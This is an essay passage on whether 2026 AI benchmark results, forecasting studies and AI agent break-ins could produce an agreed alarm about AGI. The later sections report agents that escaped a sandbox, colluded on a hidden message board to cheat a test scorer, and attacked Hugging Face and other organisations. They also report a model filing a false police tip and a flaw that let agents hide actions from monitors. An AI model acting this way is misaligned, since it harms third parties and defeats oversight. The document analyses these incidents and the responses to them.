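An agreed alarm point needs an observation that people will accept when they see it. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, should provide one because everyone sees the same score. In 2026, AI systems went from failing to passing two benchmarks that experts had designed to be unusually hard. One consists of small games that people can work out in minutes, and the other consists of mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks.

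### Two hard tests

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

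The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on these tests and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

A model's score on a level is the number of actions a fairly efficient person takes divided by the number the model takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on only the first level of every such game would score 6.7%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

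The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize published a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

Squaring the ratio exaggerates such a leap. A model that cuts its actions from four times the human number to twice the human number goes from 6% to 25%, and halving them again takes it to 100%. But the March models also failed to finish some levels. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that barely finished every level within that limit would have scored about 4%.

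The mathematics test is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection that the research institute Epoch AI assembled with professional mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched with 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on it in September and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong systems from stronger ones.

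The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the remaining problems.

### What people made of the scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". That seems inconsistent with the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize had published a second result of 99.9% the same day. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

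ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only its own notes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score without the adapter.

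The Standard result is the right one for comparing companies, but the other result seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Chollet had made a similar distinction in August, when OpenAI complained about the conditions for an earlier model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use.

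People also quoted different numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, while his foundation's table lists 62.7%. It also reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it, including lowering a rival model's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78%.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that they lacked the evidence to call it that yet. Gary Marcus disputed that it was AGI.

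People who believe that AGI has arrived disagree about when. The economist Tyler Cowen thought in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI. A later forum post, *AGI is Here*, declared its arrival because of coding agents, and conceded that the declaration might have been warranted several models earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared that Astra was AGI. All three accept the conclusion that an alarm is supposed to produce, but different systems convinced them.

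In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule doesn't rely on any single test, which an AI might pass through a shortcut, because designers can respond by making another. By this rule, Astra is not yet AGI if anyone can still design such a task, and ARC Prize is trying to design one.

The rule is awkward to use as an alarm, though, because showing that AGI has arrived would require a search for odd puzzles that finds none, and nobody has said how long the search must last. A single such puzzle is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. ARC Prize set up a small game studio and tested 414 candidate games to get the 135 in ARC-AGI-3, so a designer may give up for lack of money while such puzzles still exist.

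One could instead track how long models take to beat each new test. The first in the series went unbeaten from 2019 to 2024, and the third for less than six months. This reasonably indicates that something is speeding up, but it gives little lead time. Someone who had decided to act once a model scored 50% would have seen scores go from under 1% in the spring to above 60% at the start of autumn.

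### Reasons and dates

Deep Blue's win fits Yudkowsky's explanation that the first feats machines achieve have a hidden shortcut. Astra's result is much harder to explain as a trick engineers found for one game, because Astra is a general product and the same model that passed both tests also writes software.

ARC Prize's March paper described a subtler shortcut that is still possible. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of puzzles that resemble a test, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its first two tests, perhaps unintentionally. When Google's Gemini 3 was shown a grid of bare numbers, it reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which matches the test's colour code, although nobody had given the model that code.

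ARC-AGI-3's designers kept the scored games secret and made them different from the public ones. A company would still have had several months in which it could train on similar games it made itself. ARC Prize has presented no evidence that OpenAI did this, and practice at grid games would not explain the mathematics in any case.

A sceptic can explain both results by pointing out that games and mathematics problems have clear right answers. According to the March paper, reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. Much of people's work can't be checked that way. Carla and Dan, in the earlier example, disagreed about whether two successes of this kind should change anyone's views much.

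It is easier to document what happened to the sceptics' reasons. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series written before Astra, treats language models' poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in how they explore. ARC Prize wrote in March that reasoning models' limited ability in unfamiliar domains was a key argument that they fall short of AGI. Before the launch, it had also guessed that models would keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

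In September, with the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize reported that its guess had been wrong. It then gave a different reason for not calling Astra AGI: the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Its next tests may cover open-ended invention and AI that improves itself.

ARC Prize is moving the goalposts, but it had announced that it would. When the test came out, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the gap it measures as a moving target. The new reason is also a good one. Still, this fits the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, because the experts learned that one obstacle was gone and could not say how many were left.

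How forecasters' AGI dates changed is harder to establish, because most of the available forecasts came before the scores. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies expert judgment, asked its regular panel when AGI would exist, and it reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

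The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after that. These experts did not think AGI was near, but they answered at least two months before any model scored well above 1% on the games, so their forecasts can't show how they reacted to that result.

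Another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert has been substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures group, which builds detailed models of AI development, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecast dates had become slightly earlier and its confidence had grown somewhat.

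Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has published AGI forecasts for years. In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a forum post was titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, again two years away. That date had become about three years later while AI systems improved enormously. The forecast for the stronger form of AGI, October 2032, had hardly changed.

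The wording of the question probably explains much of this pattern, which resembles the twenty-sided die in the early reply to Yudkowsky, where the expected wait never gets shorter. To count as weakly general, one system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, answer Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Most of these tasks are no longer difficult, but someone has to test a single system on all of them, and the companies have little reason to do so. A forecaster can therefore predict a later date without becoming more sceptical about AI.

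### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out in advance which events would lead people to agree, starting with a tournament in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, took part over four months. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

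The experts and superforecasters were closer on what AI would do in the next few years. The experts expected it to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, years earlier than either group expected.

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the participants hadn't engaged properly with one another. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the concerned group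 a median of 31. Both groups read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls where each person had to summarise the other's view.

By the end of the study, both sides could state the other's case well. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4, a development outside the study.

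Such stubbornness is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with an opponent and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The participants' main task was to look for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate. They and the researchers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best few dozen. These are some of the median estimates of catastrophe, depending on whether the event happens:

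| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 1.00% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their minds | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32% |
| Major powers go to war | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 19% |
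| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |

The first event was among the best for bringing the two sides together. Even so, the researchers calculated that learning whether it had happened would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The reason is partly arithmetic. A person who gives something a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So anyone whose estimate is very low must expect it to stay low. The 5% is an average that includes all the futures where nothing alarming happens, and the sceptics thought those were nearly certain, giving the first event only a 1% chance.

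If it did happen, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried, but would still be at only 1%, while the other side stayed at 25%. So a frightening test result might well alarm people who are calm now without bringing them into agreement with those who were already alarmed.

The mathematics row shows that some milestones would barely change forecasters' views. The sceptics thought there was a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast if it did. The concerned would become slightly less worried. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, though the study's exact criteria may require more than that. Rosenberg and colleagues found that several other popular indicators would also have little effect, including faster near-term economic growth and apps written entirely by AI.

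Each group would learn most if people it trusts changed their minds. For the sceptics, these were other superforecasters. For the concerned, they were respected alignment researchers, though a question about economic growth up to 2070 was an exception. The researchers suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising information had emerged. That is sensible, but it also resembles how the students in the smoke-filled room took their cues from one another.

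The study is a limited test of the claim about AGI. It had 22 participants, and they considered each event separately, so it can't show whether ten surprises in a row would have brought their views closer. It also focused on catastrophe. Both groups largely agreed that something like AGI was coming, giving about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would kill everyone and how fast change would come. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

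### No threshold to notice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think it is a mistake to look for a recognisable moment, but for nearly the opposite reasons to Yudkowsky's. They made the case in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, when people were arguing over whether o3 was AGI. The essay contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the bomb explode could doubt that it worked, and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is true of AGI.

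AGI's arrival won't be obvious, they say, because each kind of definition has a different problem. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, nobody can tell in a laboratory whether a new model qualifies, because that depends on what businesses and laws allow it to do. If it means thinking as people do, nobody can see inside an AI system well enough to tell. If it means passing tests, companies will build systems that pass the tests but may be of little use elsewhere.

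The effects will not be immediate either, because businesses need years to build products, train staff and reorganise around a new technology. They took decades to do this with electricity and computers. The two authors also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and expect that people can keep control of a system at any level of ability by choosing how they deploy it. Nobody should therefore change their plans because a company announces that it has built AGI.

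Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Yudkowsky, who made an exception for a running AGI. They think people would keep arguing even then. Brockman's announcement in September 2026 fits their view quite well. Either Astra was not AGI and Brockman, one of the best-informed people in the industry, was wrong about his own product, or it was AGI and hardly anybody changed their plans.

Their argument is weaker on what happens after the threshold. Ignoring a threshold that nobody can recognise makes sense if nothing sudden follows it. But if an AI system could improve its successors quickly, or resist the people running it, a threshold that nobody notices would be the worst kind. They doubt that self-improvement will speed things up without limit, though they admit they may be wrong and want early warning systems for it. A warning system would need its own alarm point, and people would have to agree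 on what the alarm meant, which is the same problem Yudkowsky raised.

Some of their evidence is also dated. They listed learning on the fly as an open research problem for systems like o3. Sixteen months later, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played and kept track of them in a shorthand it invented for each game. They could fairly say that the problem is still open, because Astra learned by taking notes, without any lasting change to the model, but that distinction may not matter to an employer who wants a machine to pick up a new job.

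### What convergence would look like

Experts could come to agree without anyone announcing it, so it helps to measure how much they disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts from the institute's panel to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Suppose each expert's own uncertainty about the date of AGI has a standard deviation of ten years, and their central dates also differ with a standard deviation of ten years. Both variances are 100, so disagreement makes up half the total variance. If new evidence halves the spread of their central dates to five years, disagreement contributes only 25 out of 125, or a fifth. The experts would agree more closely even though each was as unsure as before, and a consensus alarm doesn't require them to be any more certain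 than that.

The panel and the question both have to stay the same, because a change in either can look like a change of opinion. But a question can be kept too long, as happened on Metaculus, where one ended up measuring interest in an old video game.

It would also help to know beforehand what people think a result would mean. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and its effects on society, given various hypothetical test results. If one of those results occurs and the forecasters change their forecasts as they said they would, they share at least a way of reading the evidence. Yudkowsky expected people to find a new objection once a result arrived, even if they had said beforehand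 that it would matter.

Agreement among the panel would count against Yudkowsky's prediction only if the experts agreed that AGI was near. Agreement on a date around 2035 would be close to what he said would not happen, but the same degree of agreement around 2050 would mean the experts saw no hurry.

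## Agent break-ins and training pauses, 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations without any person telling them to. A break-in has a victim, so it should be harder to explain away than a high test score. These break-ins did little lasting damage, so they were near misses, but they are still the best test so far of whether harm can produce consensus alarm.

### What the agents did

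Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. It had been testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers.

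The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave in writing was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

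The agents had already obtained answers by cheating, but had concluded that the scorer might reject them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part. One other agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent posted the word "GO".

METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, took no payment for the investigation. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and almost all their data came from one week in July. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

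In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know the board existed. They had the damaged system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. This could happen without anyone hiding their fear, as the students did in Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room, because the people who had seen the warning signs were not the ones who could stop the tests.

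Other companies had incidents too. Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several:

- Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during a badly configured test.
- In May a Gemini model, made by Google, did the same to three companies.
- In June an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.
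- In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide.

Anthropic did not disclose the false tip until 9 October, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). By later that month, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

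Yet the attack can support opposite views of AGI. Dan, who in the earlier example took surprising feats seriously, would point out that hundreds of agents divided up the work and found previously unknown security flaws. Carla could reply that they got in one another's way, spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and ran without OpenAI's usual protections. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, the rate at which models compromised infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

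### Why a company might pause alone

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and OpenAI separately held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

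In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They succeeded by finding new flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

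OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses the day before. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired everything affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

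Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These are real sacrifices, not publicity. But a company that has just had a break-in has reasons to pause that its competitors don't share. In the version of Ana and Ben's problem where each gains 2 by carrying on while the other halts, neither halts. Suppose Ana's agents have now attacked somebody, and she would lose an extra 4 to lawsuits, lost customers and further accidents if she carried on as before. If Ben carries on, she loses 3 by halting and 4 by carrying on. If Ben halts, she gains 1 by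 halting and loses 2 by carrying on (2 − 4 = −2). She should therefore halt whatever Ben does.

Ben has had no accident, so he still does better by carrying on. Harm can therefore stop laboratories one at a time without their agreeing to stop. Ana will start again once she has fixed whatever made carrying on so damaging, as OpenAI did after 11 days.

OpenAI's August measures are also an imperfect test of whether harm prompts action, because OpenAI attributed them partly to Astra's hacking ability, a danger it had identified by testing the model.

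The most lasting change may be a rule about alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, the staff on duty must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small-scale agreed alarm point, and it removes most of the embarrassment of stopping a colleague's expensive experiment. The rule might have helped in July. The monitoring software OpenAI had by late August would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but no such monitors were running on those tests.

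### What governments did

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order puts no obligations on companies. It gave officials until late November to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider, and did not specify whether they would have to publish the draft.

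Trump then named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October. A month later the Justice Department announced its own task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, although nobody had misused the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The memorandum also includes a request for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

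After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the talks to cover good practice in testing advanced models.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, but said "we have to be careful".

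Some other measures look like responses to the attack but had started earlier. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. New York's law on the most capable models takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state had settled its terms by April.

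Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September in direct response. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. The briefing created no binding obligations.

The midterm elections on 3 November may have a greater effect. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the companies. Later that month, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027.

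### Concern, votes and money

Americans were worried by then. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll in which 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans held that view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The comparable figure in YouGov's April 2023 poll was 46%. The two pollsters worded the question differently, so only part of that increase may be real.

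Most Americans who were concerned that AI could threaten human survival did not choose a halt. Quinnipiac found that 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% would only slow down. Even if everyone in the 30% was also among the 73% who were concerned, 43% of Americans were concerned but did not choose to stop development. Some of them may think that slowing down is enough, or that a halt would hand the lead to China.

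Many were thinking of other dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll published in October, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

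In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota worried first that self-driving trucks would replace him, then brought up *The Terminator*. He used the 1984 film to describe a fear that had other causes.

It is also unclear whether the break-ins caused the worry. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that concern had risen recently, but its poll came two months after the attack and a week after Amodei's essay.

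AI came up in the midterms mainly through data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one nearby. In earlier CBS polling, much of the opposition came from worries about the environment and resources. CBS News (2026) found in its national exit poll that the economy was still the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

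On the day of the White House accord, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The higher valuation shows that investors were not frightened away. It is weak evidence of whether they thought the danger was real or when they expect AGI, because an investor who believes AGI is near may want shares in a company that could build it.

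Bill Gates wrote on 30 September that "the world isn't awake to the dangers of this technology". Quinnipiac published its 73% figure the same day. Gates may have meant that people were not doing enough, which is a fair criticism. But a worried person who read his post and didn't see the polls could conclude that hardly anybody else was worried.

### Three claims people might have agreed on

The incidents bear on whether AI agents are secure, whether development should slow down, and whether AGI is near. People can easily mistake agreement on one of these questions for agreement on another.

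| Claim | AI companies | US and Chinese governments | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are not yet secure | Widely accepted | Accepted in part, through the accord and the incident channel | Most see a high risk of hacking |
| Development should slow down | Several leaders say so, but not Meta's | Trump refuses | Most say so |
| AGI is near | Some leaders say so, with no shared date | No joint position | These polls did not ask |

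People who disagreed about AGI came to agree that AI agents were insecure. OpenAI admitted the problem in detail, other companies disclosed incidents of their own, and rival companies met to sign an accord on controls. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", yet he signed that accord and agreed with China on a channel for reporting incidents, which would be pointless if he expected none. People could easily accept that agents were insecure, because even someone who thinks AGI is a century away can want better security.

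Slowing down has support from the public and from several of the people who would have to do it, but not from President Trump. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), as in Quinnipiac's poll, Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Newspapers reported both sides of the disagreement between Trump and the public, so it is fairly well known. That makes slowing down an ordinary political dispute that elections can decide. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do better, so it isn't obvious whom a worried voter should choose.

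There was no comparable agreement that AGI is near, although a careless reader could infer one from the official language. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under Trump's order, "super intelligence" covers everything that "AI" covered before, so the American name does not imply that the two countries were preparing for machines far more capable than people.

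The renaming also makes it harder to raise an alarm in the future. A president who wanted to warn the country that superintelligence was close would have to explain that he did not mean the software that agencies already use.

### Grace, Soares and the law of continued failure

Soares's pessimism about warning shots has so far held up well for the federal government. Four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Ansari was still asking how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry. But this is an early and fairly easy test of Soares's view, because the agents killed nobody and the government took five years to restrict funding for the virus research he used as his example.

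Grace's account, in which concern spreads from person to person, fits the companies better. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. More than a thousand AI employees published their letter a week later, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins two days after that. The attack can't explain all of this, because organisers must have been collecting signatures for the letter beforehand. Anthropic may have checked its records only because of OpenAI's trouble, but concern can spread that way in Grace's account too.

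OpenAI is a mixed case for Yudkowsky's law of continued failure. The company overhauled its security in August, and a model escaped again in September, which seems to fit the law. But OpenAI responded better in September, when it promptly contained the escape and paused training. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led to their discovery.

The law describes the White House's response more accurately. After agents had acted without instructions, the administration renamed the technology and turned to a more familiar worry, announcing a task force against criminals and foreign spies.

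Grace's account seems to describe the year best overall, though concern spread fastest among people who already worked on AI. At the government level, that concern led mostly to voluntary promises.

### The year on the five-part test

The events of 2026 did not meet the two conditions that concern AGI. Most researchers, company heads and governments did not publicly interpret the break-ins as showing that AGI was near, so people could not know that others shared that interpretation. In its account, OpenAI warned of losing control of AI but did not suggest a date for AGI. The events would come close to meeting both conditions if the conditions concerned insecurity instead.

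The public learned of the incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Outsiders learned in July about behaviour that an OpenAI team had first seen in May, and Anthropic's disclosure came three months after the false tip to the police. Such incidents are a poor fire alarm if companies can delay disclosing them for months. Outside evaluators working in the laboratories could shorten the delay if their contracts let them publish what they find.

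Speaking up was less risky than it had been in late 2024. Heads of rival companies had admitted their fears in public, and a member of Congress could openly propose banning superintelligence. But Trump's ridicule still gave executives reason to be cautious, since they depended on his government for contracts. The condition about reputation is therefore only partly met.

The warning came early enough only if the remaining work can be finished before AGI arrives. OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, roughly 1% of the six years of preparation in the earlier example. That was long enough to repair some test environments, but an enforceable agreement between rival companies and governments would take far longer. By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed mainly to keep talking.
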